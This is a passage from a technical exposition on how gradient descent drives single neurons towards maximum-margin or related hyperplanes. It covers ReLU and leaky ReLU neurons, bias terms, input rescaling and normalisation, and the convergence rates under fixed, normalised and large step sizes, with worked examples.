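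The neuron starts in the maximum-margin direction, but its limiting hyperplane passes through the negative point, so the margin is zero. The training loss still tends to its lowest possible value, so monitoring it would not detect the failure.

*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a similar situation, the parameters of two ReLU neurons with logistic loss converge in direction even though the neurons' shared bias fluctuates around zero. Each time the bias changes sign, both neurons switch on or off for one of the three training points. The model also has a region of zero gradient that gradient descent can't leave.

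### The problem that the ReLU neuron solves

The limits in both two-point examples solve the same problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to w·x_i ≥ 1 for every positive point and w·x_j ≤ 0 for every negative point.

Unlike in the hard-margin problem, the negative points only have to be on the correct side of the hyperplane or on it. With a positive point at (1, 0) and a negative point at (−½, 1), the solution is (1, 0), and the negative point's constraint makes no difference. If the negative point is at (1, 1) instead, the solution is (1, −1).

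For gradient flow, we can prove that this holds in general if the neuron stays active on all positive points from some time on. The total loss is then

F(w) = Σ₊ e^(−w·x_i) + Σ₋ max(1, e^(w·x_j)),

where the first sum runs over the positive points and the second over the negative ones. This function is convex, although the ReLU loss as a whole is not. Gradient flow lowers F towards n₋, and since no finite w reaches that value, the length of w grows without bound.

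Let ū be the solution scaled to length 1, and let m be the smallest pre-activation of any positive point under ū. At w = rū, every positive point has a pre-activation of at least rm and no negative point is active, so F exceeds n₋ by at most n₊e^(−rm), where n₊ is the number of positive points.

Another vector of length r can give all positive points a pre-activation above rm only if it makes some negative point active. If the largest pre-activation of a negative point is δ > 0, the smallest pre-activation of a positive point is at most rm + Cδ, where C depends only on the data. This lowers the loss of the worst positive point by at most Cδe^(−rm), but raises the loss of the negative point by at least δ. For large r the increase is greater than the decrease, so F is at least n₋ + e^(−rm) for every vector of length r.

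It follows that for any ε > 0 and any long enough w, the vector (1 + ε)‖w‖ū has a loss no higher than that of w. This is the inequality from which Ji and colleagues derived convergence in direction for linear neurons, and the rest of their argument applies here too. (It does not directly cover gradient descent with finite steps, because the gradient jumps when a negative point becomes active. In the example above, the jumps did not change the limit.)

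Data like those in the fourth outcome are not unusual. Suppose the inputs are independent and symmetrically distributed around the origin, and the labels do not depend on them. The maximum-margin direction of the positive points then classifies each negative point correctly with probability ½, and all n₋ of them with probability 2^(−n₋), about one in a million for 20 negative points. So in most such data sets, at least one negative point ends up exactly on the limiting hyperplane if the neuron stays active on all positive points.

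### Stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one randomly drawn training point at each step instead of all of them. Xu and colleagues analysed it for the ReLU neuron with step sizes (k+1)^(−s), where k is the number of steps already taken and s is between ½ and 1.

They assume that the weights classify every point correctly from some step on. After that, only positive points change the weights, and the size of each change is proportional to the loss of the drawn point, so the randomness fades as the loss falls. They use this to show that the total variance added by the steps is at most a multiple of log t, without the usual assumption that the gradient's variance is bounded.

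The expected average of the weight vectors over the first t steps converges in direction to the maximum-margin direction of the positive points, with a squared error at most of order 1/log t. A similar result holds if the weights stay in a region where the neuron is active on only some of the positive points. Neither result shows that the direction converges in an individual run.

The assumption about staying in one region is strong, since it excludes all data sets of the fourth kind. Xu and colleagues give one class of data that satisfies it, in which any two inputs have a positive inner product if their labels match and a negative one if they differ. Every gradient step then raises the pre-activations of all positively labeled points and lowers those of all negatively labeled points. They exclude only initializations at which the neuron is inactive on every point.

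That exclusion is too narrow. The points (1, 0) and (−½, 1) satisfy the condition on the products, and a neuron that starts at (−1, 1) is active on the negative point. With small steps, SGD then makes the neuron inactive on both points, as gradient flow does. Requiring the neuron to be active on at least one positive point at the start is enough.

Xu and colleagues add that appending a 1 to each positive input and a −1 to each negative input makes any separable data set satisfy the condition. However, this method uses the label as an input, so it doesn't work for a new point whose label is unknown.

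*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) studies two-layer networks on data with the same property. Under further assumptions on the data, and with small initial weights, the hidden neurons that respond to a class align with the maximum-margin direction of that class alone.

### Leaky ReLU

The leaky ReLU is σ(z) = max(αz, z), with a slope α between 0 and 1 for negative z. At α = 1 the neuron is linear, and at α = 0 it is a ReLU neuron. (Xu and colleagues swap these two cases in their text, but their formulas are correct.)

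When α > 0, every training point has a nonzero pull at every w. A misclassified positive point has loss e^(α|u|), and a correctly classified negative point has loss e^(−αu). In both cases the pull is α times the loss. In the other two cases the pull equals the loss, so the pull of each point is always at least α times its loss.

This guarantees that gradient flow classifies all points correctly after a finite time. Let ŵ be the hard-margin solution. The velocity of w has a product with ŵ of at least the sum of all the pulls, which is at least αL, where L is the total loss. Hence the gradient has a length of at least αL/‖ŵ‖, and the loss satisfies

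dL/dt ≤ −α²L²/‖ŵ‖².

So 1/L grows at a rate of at least α²/‖ŵ‖², and L falls below 1 by time ‖ŵ‖²/α². A misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, so every point is classified correctly from then on.

Once the neuron classifies every point correctly, the total loss is

Σ₊ e^(−w·x_i) + Σ₋ e^(αw·x_j).

This is the exponential loss of a linear neuron on a modified data set, in which α multiplies every negative input. By the theorem for linear neurons, w converges in direction to the maximum-margin direction of the modified data. Xu and colleagues outline the same argument. In terms of the original points, the limit solves this problem:

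minimise ½‖w‖² subject to w·x_i ≥ 1 for every positive point and w·x_j ≤ −1/α for every negative point.

The neuron thus maximises the smallest signed output, yσ(w·x), among weight vectors of a given length, whereas an ordinary maximum-margin classifier maximises the smallest signed pre-activation, y(w·x). Because the leaky ReLU multiplies negative pre-activations by α, a negative point needs a signed margin 1/α times as large as a positive point's to produce the same signed output.

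For the positive point (1, 0) and the negative point (−½, 1), the constraints are w₁ ≥ 1 and ½w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1/α. The shortest vector that meets the second constraint is (0.4/α, −0.8/α). If α is at most 0.4, this vector also meets the first constraint, so the negative point alone determines the direction (½, −1). For larger α, both constraints hold with equality, and the solution is (1, ½ − 1/α).

| Slope α | Limiting direction | Distance of (1, 0) | Distance of (−½, 1) |
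|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ReLU) | (1, 0) | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| above 0, up to 0.4 | (½, −1) | 0.447 | 1.118 |
| 0.5 | (1, −1.5) | 0.555 | 1.109 |
| 0.8 | (1, −0.75) | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| 1 (linear) | (1, −0.5) | 0.894 | 0.894 |

The limiting direction is discontinuous at α = 0. The correctly classified negative point contributes nothing to a ReLU neuron's gradient, but with even a tiny positive slope, that point eventually determines the whole direction. Its contribution, αe^(−αu), starts small but decays so slowly that it ends up larger than the positive point's.

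With a small slope, this takes a long time. For α = 0.01, a common choice in practice, gradient flow from (1, 0) at first behaves almost as it does for the ReLU neuron. The ratio w₂/w₁ is about −0.2 at t = 100, −0.9 at t = 1,000 and −1.9 at t = 100,000, and its limit is −2. It passes −0.5, the maximum-margin direction, at around t = 360, so stopping early would give a better margin here than training to the limit.

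The margin can be much smaller than in the previous example. For the positive points (1, 0) and (−1, 1) and the negative point (−1, −1), the leaky ReLU neuron reaches the maximum-margin direction (1, 2) if α is at least 1/3. With α = 0.01, the negative point must have a signed margin of at least 100, and the solution becomes (49.5, 50.5). Its hyperplane passes about 0.014 from the point (−1, 1), while the best possible margin is 0.447.

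The vector ŵ/α always meets the constraints, so the solution is no longer than ‖ŵ‖/α. Every positive point is therefore at least α times the maximum margin from the hyperplane, and every negative point is at least the full maximum margin from it.

### Squared loss

With squared loss, the weights can converge to a finite vector. If many vectors fit all the targets exactly, the one that gradient flow reaches depends partly on the starting point.

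Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, begin with strictly increasing activations such as the leaky ReLU. If gradient flow converges to zero loss, it converges to the zero-loss weight vector nearest to the initialization. This is because each target y fixes the pre-activation at σ⁻¹(y), so the weights must satisfy a system of linear equations, as they do for a linear neuron.

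For a leaky ReLU neuron with targets +1 and −1, the equations are w·x_i = 1 for positive points and w·x_j = −1/α for negative ones. The exponential loss gives the same constraints with inequalities instead of equalities, and the solutions can be very different. With a positive point (1, 0), a negative point (−½, 1) and α = 0.01, the only solution to the equations is w = (1, −99.5), whose hyperplane is 0.01 from the positive point.

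A ReLU neuron outputs 0 whenever its pre-activation is not positive, so a target of 0 only requires the pre-activation to be at most 0, which makes the limit harder to predict. Vardi and Shamir use the inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ) with targets 16, 18 and 0. They start from w = 0 and take the ReLU's slope at zero to be positive. The shortest weight vector with zero loss is (5, −1, 0). Gradient flow converges to this vector if γ = 0, but if γ = 5 it converges to (5, −1, s) with s between −0.22 and −0.2.

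This happens because w₂ first rises and only later falls to −1. While w₂ is positive, the neuron is active on the third point, whose target is 0, so gradient flow reduces the output there by lowering w₃. Once the neuron becomes inactive on this point, w₃ stops changing, so the final weights depend on a point that no longer affects the gradient at the end of training.

Vardi and Shamir use this example to prove that no useful function of the weights describes the implicit bias exactly. Suppose gradient flow always converged to the zero-loss vector with the lowest value of some function R(w). The vectors (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 have zero loss for every γ, but which of them gradient flow converges to depends on γ, so R must have the same value at each vector it reaches. Vardi and Shamir then rotate and rescale the data to show that R must be constant everywhere except possibly at zero.

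The limit can still be described approximately. If gradient flow from w = 0 converges to zero loss, its limit is at most twice as long as the shortest zero-loss vector w*. The distance from w(t) to w* never increases, by the same inequality that ruled out escape to infinity for a sigmoid neuron with attainable targets. The limit is therefore no farther from w* than the origin is, so its length is at most 2‖w*‖.

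Lee, Sim and Ye (2022), in *Support Vectors and Gradient Dynamics of Single-Neuron ReLU Networks*, use a similar argument to find starts from which a point with a positive target stays active. For inputs without negative entries, positive targets and a vector w* with zero loss, they prove that the neuron remains active on x_j if it is active there at the start and

‖w(0) − w*‖ < y_j/‖x_j‖.

The right side is the distance from w* to the nearest weight vector at which the neuron is inactive on x_j. Since w(t) never gets farther from w*, it can't reach such a vector. If w(t) starts too far from w*, gradient flow may fit only some of the points. They show that in two dimensions, when the inputs span the plane, gradient flow from a tiny initial weight vector with a suitable initial gradient always reaches the global minimum.

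The neuron behaves more regularly on high-dimensional random data. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider labels of comparable size and inputs whose effective dimension d₂ is at least of order n² and d_∞ at least of order n^1.5. They start with small weights that make the neuron active on every point. With high probability, the neuron then stays active on the points with positive labels and fits them exactly, and becomes permanently inactive on those with negative labels.

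They compare the limit with the shortest vector that satisfies w·x_i = y_i for positive labels and w·x_j ≤ 0 for negative ones. If all positive labels equal 1, this is the problem that the ReLU neuron solves under exponential loss, except that the positive points must have a pre-activation of exactly 1. For d independent standard normal inputs, the distance between the two vectors is of order √(n₋/d), and the length of the shortest vector is of order √(n₊/d). So if the classes are of similar size, the relative difference between the vectors does not vanish as d grows.

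The starting weights also affect the result in high dimensions. In simulations by Lai and colleagues with random starting weights, the neuron stayed inactive on the positively labeled points where it was inactive at the start, and gradient descent converged to a local minimum.

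## Does a neuron with a bias term reach the same hyperplane as a support vector machine?

In general it does not. A neuron with a bias computes w·x + b, and gradient descent trains b like any other weight. Under logistic loss, the neuron therefore converges to the hyperplane that minimises ‖w‖² + b² subject to the margin constraints, while a support vector machine minimises ‖w‖² alone. The b² term favours hyperplanes close to the origin, so shifting the inputs can change the result. Rescaling, whitening and batch normalisation can also change it, because they change the coordinates in which the norm is computed.

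### A weight on a constant input

If we append a 1 to every input and b to the weight vector, the product (w, b)·(x, 1) equals w·x + b. In this extended space the neuron has no bias, so the convergence theorem applies, and (w, b) converges in direction to the solution of

minimise ½(‖w‖² + b²) subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

Soudry and colleagues remark that the usual support vector machine has the same constraints but no b² in its objective.

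In both problems, w is the sum of the terms α_i y_i x_i, with α_i ≥ 0. The KKT conditions differ only for the bias. The neuron's solution has b = Σ α_i y_i, whereas the support vector machine requires Σ α_i y_i = 0. If the support vector machine's solution has b = 0, it satisfies both sets of conditions and the two hyperplanes are the same.

### One input and two points

For a positive point at 10 and a negative point at −1, the constraints are 10w + b ≥ 1 and w − b ≥ 1. Adding them gives 11w ≥ 2, so the support vector machine's solution is w = 2/11 and b = −9/11. Its threshold, −b/w, is 4.5, halfway between the points.

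The neuron's solution is w = ½ and b = −½, which puts the threshold at 1. To check it, reflect the extended negative point (−1, 1) to get (1, −1). Then

(½, −½) = ½·(1, −1) + 0·(10, 1),

and the signed margins are 1 for the negative point and 4.5 for the positive one. All the KKT conditions hold, and only the negative point is a support vector. The threshold is 2 away from the nearest point, compared with 5.5 for the support vector machine.

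If the constant input is B instead of 1, with weight v, then b = Bv. Gradient descent minimises w² + v² = w² + b²/B², so a larger B penalises the bias less. While only the negative point is a support vector, (w, v) has the direction (1, −B) and the threshold is B². The signed margin of the positive point is then (10 − B²)/(1 + B²), which falls to 1 at B² = 4.5. For B² ≥ 4.5, both points are support vectors and the threshold stays at 4.5.

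| B² | Threshold | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Changing the constant input has the same effect as changing the learning rate of the bias. The slope of the loss in v is B times its slope in b, and a change in v changes b by B times as much. A gradient step on v with learning rate η therefore changes b by the same amount as a step directly on b with learning rate ηB².

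Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, study separate learning rates, η for the weights and η′ for the biases. They conclude that gradient descent minimises ‖w‖² + ρb² with ρ = (η/η′)², but their proof counts the factor B only once, and the correct value is ρ = η/η′. In the example, only the negative point contributes late in training. If its pull is P, each step adds ηP to w and subtracts η′P from b. With η′ = 2η, the threshold therefore tends to 2, which matches the corrected ρ, whereas their formula gives 4.

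### Many inputs and unequal classes

With many inputs, the effect of the penalty on b depends on how long the input vectors are. Suppose that n training points are nearly orthogonal, that each has squared length R², and that all of them are support vectors. The weights must then contribute 1 − b to the signed margin of each positive point and 1 + b to that of each negative point. This requires

‖w‖² ≈ (n₊(1 − b)² + n₋(1 + b)²)/R²,

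where n₊ and n₋ are the class sizes. Adding b²/B² and minimising over b gives

b = (n₊ − n₋)/(n + R²/B²).

The support vector machine has the same formula without R²/B². With 600 positive and 400 negative points, each with 20,000 standard normal inputs, R² is about 20,000. The support vector machine's bias is about 0.2, but a neuron with constant input 1 ends with a bias of about 0.01, relative to a signed margin of 1. Dividing every input by √20,000 makes R² about 1, and the two biases nearly agree. The formula is a special case of the approximation that Mor and Carmon derive for Gaussian classes, in which the bias is proportional to 1/(M + ρ) and M depends on the data but not on ρ.

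Starting the bias at a different value doesn't correct it, because the limit doesn't depend on the starting value. For the same reason, adding a fixed offset to the pre-activation during training doesn't change the limit. Mor and Carmon prove this for the logit-adjustment loss, which adds such offsets to compensate for unequal class sizes. Subtracting the offset after training does move the hyperplane. Dividing the signed margins of each class by its own constant δ_y inside the loss also moves it, because this changes the constraints to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ δ_y.

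### Two ways to get the support vector machine's hyperplane

The first is to penalise the weights but not the bias. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) proves that when w and b minimise the logistic loss plus λ‖w‖², the direction of w and the ratio b/‖w‖ both converge to those of the support vector machine as λ shrinks to zero. In the one-input example the threshold is 4.5 for every λ > 0. At the minimum the slope of the loss in b is zero, so the two points' contributions to it cancel, which requires their signed margins to be equal. Gradient descent without a penalty never reaches a point where the slopes in b and w are both zero.

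The second method removes b from training. Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, train w on the differences between positive and negative points, with the loss

Σ log(1 + exp(−w·(x_i − x_j))),

summed over all pairs of a positive point x_i and a negative point x_j. The bias cancels in each difference. They prove that w converges in direction to the support vector machine's solution, after which one sets b so that the hyperplane lies halfway between the nearest points of the two classes. The number of pairs is n₊n₋, which can be large, but in their experiments with a network on two classes of CIFAR-10 images, a few percent of the pairs gave test accuracy comparable to ordinary training.

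### Shifting the inputs

Adding the same vector to every input moves the support vector machine's hyperplane by that vector. The neuron's hyperplane can also change its direction. For the positive point (11, 1) and the negative point (9, 1), the support vector machine gives the line x₁ = 10, with margin 1. The neuron's solution is

w = (1, −5), b = −5,

which also gives both points a signed margin of 1. Its squared length, including b², is 51, compared with 101 for w = (1, 0) and b = −10. But its margin is only 1/√26 ≈ 0.196. If we first subtract (10, 1) from both inputs, the points become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the neuron reaches the maximum margin.

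The second input is 1 for both points, so its weight acts as another bias. Splitting the required offset of −10 between w₂ and b reduces the total squared length, but a nonzero w₂ tilts the hyperplane. A larger constant input B reduces the tilt, since w₂ = −10/(1 + B²), but no finite B removes it.

Nar and colleagues prove a general bound for this situation. Suppose that r_k·x = Δ_k for every training point, for some orthonormal vectors r_k, and scale (w, b) so that w·x differs by 2 between the nearest points of the two classes. The neuron's margin is then at most

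1/√(1/γ² + b² Σ Δ_k²),

where γ is the support vector machine's margin. In the example, γ = 1, b = −5 and Δ = 1, and the bound is exact. It might suggest that a larger shift always does more harm, but b also depends on the shift. If the second input is c instead of 1, then w₂ = −10c/(1 + c²), which is largest in size at c = 1. At c = 100 the margin is back to 0.995, because the second input is then itself a large constant input.

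Centring the data does not always solve the problem. *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks* (Nar and Sastry, 2019) shows that the bound requires only the support vectors to satisfy the condition, and these can be far from the origin even if the data have mean zero. For instance, adding the negative point (−20, −2) to the example makes the mean zero. The new point is far from both hyperplanes, so neither moves, and the neuron's margin is still 0.196.

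### Rescaling and whitening

The units of the inputs affect the hyperplane even without a bias. For a positive point (1, 1) and a negative point (−1, −1), the maximum-margin direction is (1, 1), with margin 1.414. If we record the second input in millimetres instead of centimetres, the points become (1, 10) and (−1, −10), and the neuron converges to the direction (1, 10). In the original units this is the direction (1, 100), with margin 1.01. The second weight gains one factor of 10 from the rescaled data and another from the conversion back to the original units, just as the bias gains two factors of B. A support vector machine trained on the rescaled inputs gives the same hyperplane as the neuron.

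More generally, suppose we train on Mx instead of x, where M is an invertible matrix. A weight vector w′ on the new inputs gives the same output as w = Mᵀw′ on the old ones. Gradient descent then favours a small ‖w′‖, but the corresponding ‖w‖ can be large.

Whitening uses an M that removes correlations between the inputs and gives every direction in the data the same scale. *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the training points are linearly independent and there are at least as many inputs as points, the whitened points are orthogonal and have length 1. The sum of the reflected points then gives each of them a signed margin of exactly 1, so it solves the hard-margin problem. Every training point becomes a support vector, however far apart the original points were. For (1, 0) and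 (2, 1), both with label +1, the neuron ends at (1, −1) in the original coordinates, the same direction that squared loss gives without whitening.

Wadia and colleagues warn that whitening can also destroy information needed to generalize to new data. Computing the transformation from the training and test points together makes every test point orthogonal to every training point if the neuron has at least as many inputs as there are points in total. A neuron that starts from zero weights then has a pre-activation of zero on every test point, so it can't classify them. They expect little effect when the points greatly outnumber the inputs.

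### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales the pre-activation during training instead of transforming the inputs beforehand. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models*, analyse a linear neuron with output

g · (w·x − w·x̄)/s(w),

where x̄ is the mean training input, s(w) is the standard deviation of w·x over the training points, and g is a trainable scale. They assume that some w gives all the centred training points signed margin 1. With logistic loss, g = 1 at the start, and small enough initial weights and steps, they prove that all the signed margins become equal. The neuron therefore need not maximise the smallest distance to the hyperplane.

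The normalisation explains this result. Let z_i be the signed margin of the i-th centred point divided by s(w). As g grows, the point with the smallest z_i dominates the loss, so the neuron maximises a margin in which s(w) replaces ‖w‖. The mean of the z_i² is always 1, so the smallest z_i can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if all of them do. Suppose (1, 0) and (2, 1) have label +1, and (−1, 0) and (−2, −1) have label −1. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), but the batch-normalised neuron converges to (1, −1), as it would with whitened inputs. Every z_i equals 1 in that direction.

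The mean squared difference between the normalised signed margins falls at least as fast as exp(−c log² t) for some c > 0, which is faster than any power of 1/t. Without normalisation, the direction typically approaches its limit at the rate 1/log t, because the lowest-loss direction at any finite length differs slightly from the limit. For the batch-normalised neuron, the direction with equal signed margins has the lowest loss at every positive g.

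The assumption can hold only if the two classes have the same size. Each centred input sums to zero over the training points, so the pre-activations do too, and they can equal the labels only if the labels also sum to zero. The assumption is therefore more restrictive than Cao and colleagues suggest when they describe it as almost always true with at least as many inputs as random training points.

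This neuron also cannot separate all separable data, because its hyperplane always passes through the mean input. With a positive point at 10 and negative points at −1 and −100, the mean is about −30, so the neuron must misclassify at least one point. Standard batch normalisation adds a trainable shift to the output, which Cao and colleagues leave out. With the shift, the neuron can separate these points, but the shift is again a bias that gradient descent trains like any other weight.

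### Weight normalisation

Weight normalisation writes w = g v/‖v‖ and trains the length g and the vector v separately. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent for Weight Normalized Smooth Homogeneous Neural Nets* (2020) considers the method for networks, but for a single neuron without a bias we can derive its effect directly. Gradient flow leaves ‖v‖ constant, and w moves according to

dw/dt = G∥ + (g²/‖v‖²) G⊥,

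where G∥ and G⊥ are the parts of −∇L(w) parallel and perpendicular to w. So the method changes how fast w turns relative to how fast it grows.

With exponential loss on separable data, if g grows without bound and the direction converges to a separating one, the limit must still be the maximum-margin direction. Suppose the limit's margin m were smaller than the maximum γ. The nearest points would eventually dominate the gradient, so the component of −∇L along w would be about m times the sum of the pulls. The component along the maximum-margin direction is always at least γ times that sum. G⊥ would therefore keep turning w towards the maximum-margin direction, and the total turn would be unbounded, which contradicts convergence.

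In the two-point example, the direction error still shrinks only like 1/log t, even though w turns faster once g exceeds ‖v‖. This is because, with or without weight normalisation, 2w₂ − w₁ tends to log 4 while the length of w grows like log t.

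## How long does convergence take, and what does the neuron compute meanwhile?

With a fixed step size, the training loss falls like 1/t, but the margin approaches its maximum only like 1/log t. In practice, a neuron trained this way never gets very close to the maximum-margin hyperplane. Dividing each step by the current loss makes the margin converge like 1/t instead. Until it converges, the neuron resembles older classifiers. It starts out close to the rule that assigns each input to the class with the nearer mean, and on some data further training helps little.

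### The rates for a fixed step size

Soudry and colleagues derive the rates from their formula w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t). For a loss with an exponential tail and a small enough step size:

- the loss is at most of order 1/t;
- the gap between the margin and its maximum is at most of order 1/log t;
- the distance between w/‖w‖ and ŵ/‖ŵ‖ is at most of order 1/log t for almost all data sets, and log log t/log t for degenerate ones.

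They also construct data that attain these rates, except possibly for the log log t factor.

In the two-point example, the exact solution under exponential loss and gradient flow gives the following values. The maximum margin is 0.894.

| t | Loss | Margin | Gap | Angle to the maximum-margin direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.115 | 0.791 | 0.104 | 11.2° |
| 10³ | 1.25 × 10⁻³ | 0.857 | 0.037 | 4.4° |
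| 10⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.876 | 0.018 | 2.3° |
| 10¹² | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 0.885 | 0.009 | 1.1° |

From t = 10³ on, squaring t halves the gap. For large t the gap is about 0.248/log t, so the margin comes within 1% of the maximum at t ≈ 10¹² and within 0.1% at t ≈ 10¹²⁰.

The cosine of the angle converges faster, like 1/log² t, because a cosine is flat near its maximum. The margin is the smallest distance from any data point to the hyperplane, and it is not flat near its maximum because turning away from the best direction brings at least one support vector closer by an amount proportional to the angle.

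The rate of convergence also depends on the number of training points n. In *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, Ji and Telgarsky (2019) proved a rate of log n/log t for the direction under exponential loss and showed that neither factor can be improved. Replacing (0, 2) in the example with m copies of itself shows where log n comes from. Then w₂ = ½ log(1 + 4mt), and the residual tends to (0, ½ log 4m) instead of (0, log 2). With 1,000 copies, the margin at t = 10⁶ is 0.781 instead of 0.876, although the maximum-margin hyperplane is the same.

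Changing the loss does not speed up convergence much. Nacson and colleagues compared losses with pull e^(−f(u)) and concluded that an exponential tail gives the best rate with fixed steps. For heavier tails, they proved that the gap is at least of order 1/log t. For lighter tails, they have only an upper bound, which is 1/√(log t) for the pull e^(−u²). That bound is loose in the two-point example, where the gap under this pull is about 0.124/log t, half as large as under exponential loss. More generally, the pull e^(−u^ν) divides the gap by ν, so changing ν changes the constant but not the logarithmic rate.

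### Why dividing the step by the loss helps

For exponential loss and gradient flow from w = 0, we saw that −log L(w) ≥ γ‖w‖ − log n, where γ is the maximum margin. The smallest signed margin is at least −log L(w), because no single point's loss can exceed the total. Dividing by ‖w‖ gives

margin(w) ≥ γ − (log n)/‖w‖.

Time does not appear in this bound, so the convergence rate depends on how fast w gets longer. With a fixed step size, the length of w grows only like log t, because the gradient shrinks along with the loss.

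Dividing the step by the loss compensates for the shrinking gradient. If the inputs have length at most 1, the gradient's length is between γL and L, so each step has length between ηγ and η. The length of w then grows in proportion to t, and the gap shrinks like 1/t. Dividing by the length of the gradient has nearly the same effect.

Such steps can be safe because the loss surface flattens as the loss L falls. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* that the curvature is at most L, so the largest safe step grows like 1/L. At a loss of 10⁻⁶, steps of this size are a million times larger than usual.

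For gradient flow, the division changes the speed along the path but not the path itself. In the two-point example, the new time is τ = log(1 + t) + ¼ log(1 + 4t), so for large t the flow reaches at about 1.25 log t the point it used to reach at t. Gradient descent behaves similarly. With η = 1 and w(0) = 0, the margin is 0.861 after 10 steps, 0.891 after 100 and 0.8941 after 1,000. Ordinary gradient flow reaches the 100-step margin at t ≈ 4 × 10³⁴.

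### From 1/√t to 1/t² and beyond

Proving the rate 1/t for finite steps took some time. Dividing the step by L amounts to gradient descent on log L, since ∇L/L is the gradient of log L. Each step adds ηv to w, where

v = Σ q_i x_i, q_i = e^(−u_i)/L.

The shares q_i add up to 1, so v is a weighted average of the training points. The standard smoothness argument shows that a step lowers log L by at least η(1 − η/2)‖v‖². At η = 1 this guaranteed decrease is half the decrease under gradient flow over the same distance, and the resulting bound on the margin tends to γ/2 instead of γ.

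One remedy is to shrink η like 1/√t. The losses due to finite steps then add up to about ½ log t, while the length of w grows like √t. The gap is therefore at most of order log t/√t, the rate Nacson and colleagues proved for exponential loss with normalised steps.

Ji and Telgarsky removed the need to shrink η. They showed that for η ≤ 1 the length of v never increases, and that each step lowers log L by at least the average of η‖v‖² before and after the step. When we add up these averages, every ‖v‖² counts in full except the first, which counts half. With η = 1 and inputs of length at most 1, the margin is therefore at least

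γ − (log n + ½)/(γt).

They also explain that as w follows gradient descent, the shares q_i follow a related method, mirror descent, that minimises the length of v. The shortest v is the point nearest to the origin in the convex hull of the training points. This point is γ times the unit vector in the maximum-margin direction, so the steps turn towards that direction. For the logistic loss, Ji and Telgarsky prove the same rate for the margin.

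Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, speeds up convergence further. Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky introduced a momentum method in 2021, and *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) gives its margin gap as log t/t². A loss bound that Zhang and colleagues extract from the 2021 analysis makes this rate plausible. In that bound, −log L grows like γ²t² minus a term of order log t · log n, so the length of w must grow at least like t². Dividing the log t term by this length gives log t/t².

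Even an exponential rate is possible. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, cite a 2024 step-size schedule by Wang and colleagues with which gradient descent converges at a linear rate, at which the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The two-point example shows how this can happen. Doubling w leaves its direction unchanged but also doubles the residual. About five normalised steps with η = 1 then bring the component perpendicular to ŵ back to its usual size, while w remains at least twice as long as it was before the doubling, so each round at least halves the error.

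### Large constant steps

A constant step size larger than the classical limit can also speed up training, but the loss may rise at first. It can't rise in the two-point example, because the points have inner product zero, so no step lowers either signed margin. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, note that the loss can't rise whenever no two points (after reflection) have a negative inner product, which is the case if the inputs have length at most 1 and γ is at least 1/√2.

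The points (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −0.5), both with label +1, do have a negative inner product. Their maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), with margin 0.2, and the classical limit on the step size is about 6.4. With logistic loss, η = 40 and w(0) = 0, the total loss over the first six steps is

1.39, 3.43, 6.21, 10.53, 0.296, 0.0175, 0.0143.

The first step overshoots and misclassifies the second point. The next step corrects this but misclassifies the first point, and the error keeps alternating between the two. Every step also increases w₁, which raises both signed margins. By the fourth step, w₁ is large enough for the neuron to classify both points correctly, and the loss falls steadily from then on.

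With η = 5, the loss after six steps is 0.644, 45 times higher than with η = 40, yet the margin is slightly better, at 0.126 compared with 0.124. The larger steps made w longer but left w₂ at 5.1, far from its limit of 0.46. A bound on the loss therefore doesn't measure how good the hyperplane is, and most theorems about large steps are about the loss.

The exception is a 2023 theorem by Wu and colleagues, which shows that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the maximum-margin direction with any constant step size. The loss converges at a rate of 1/t and the direction at 1/log t. But the constants in these rates may grow exponentially with the step size, so the theorem does not show that large steps save time.

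*Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) proved that large step sizes η lower the loss faster. Here and in the results below, the loss is the average over the training points, the inputs have length at most 1, and training starts at w = 0. Once the loss is at most 1/η, the curvature is too, so the step size is small enough for the loss to fall at every later step. It then falls like 1/(γ²ηt), apart from logarithmic factors. The neuron reaches this stable phase in at most order max(η, n)/γ² steps.

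The proof tracks the distance from w to the fixed vector z = z₁ + (η/2γ)û, where û is the maximum-margin direction and z₁ is a shorter multiple of it. A large step adds an overshoot of η²‖∇L‖² to the squared distance. But every training point also pulls w along û, and the second part of z is just long enough for this progress to cancel the overshoot. What remains is

‖w(t+1) − z‖² ≤ ‖w(t) − z‖² + 2η(L(z₁) − L(w(t))),

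which holds for every step size. Adding this up over all steps bounds the average loss, even while the loss oscillates.

A larger η makes the stable phase faster but may delay it. For a budget of T steps, Wu and colleagues balance the two effects by setting η = γ²T/120, which gives a final loss of order log²T/(γ⁴T²). They also construct two data points for which a loss that never rises stays above a constant times 1/t. However, their bound on the length of w grows with η, which they say prevents them from proving a good margin when η grows with T.

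### How long does the oscillation last?

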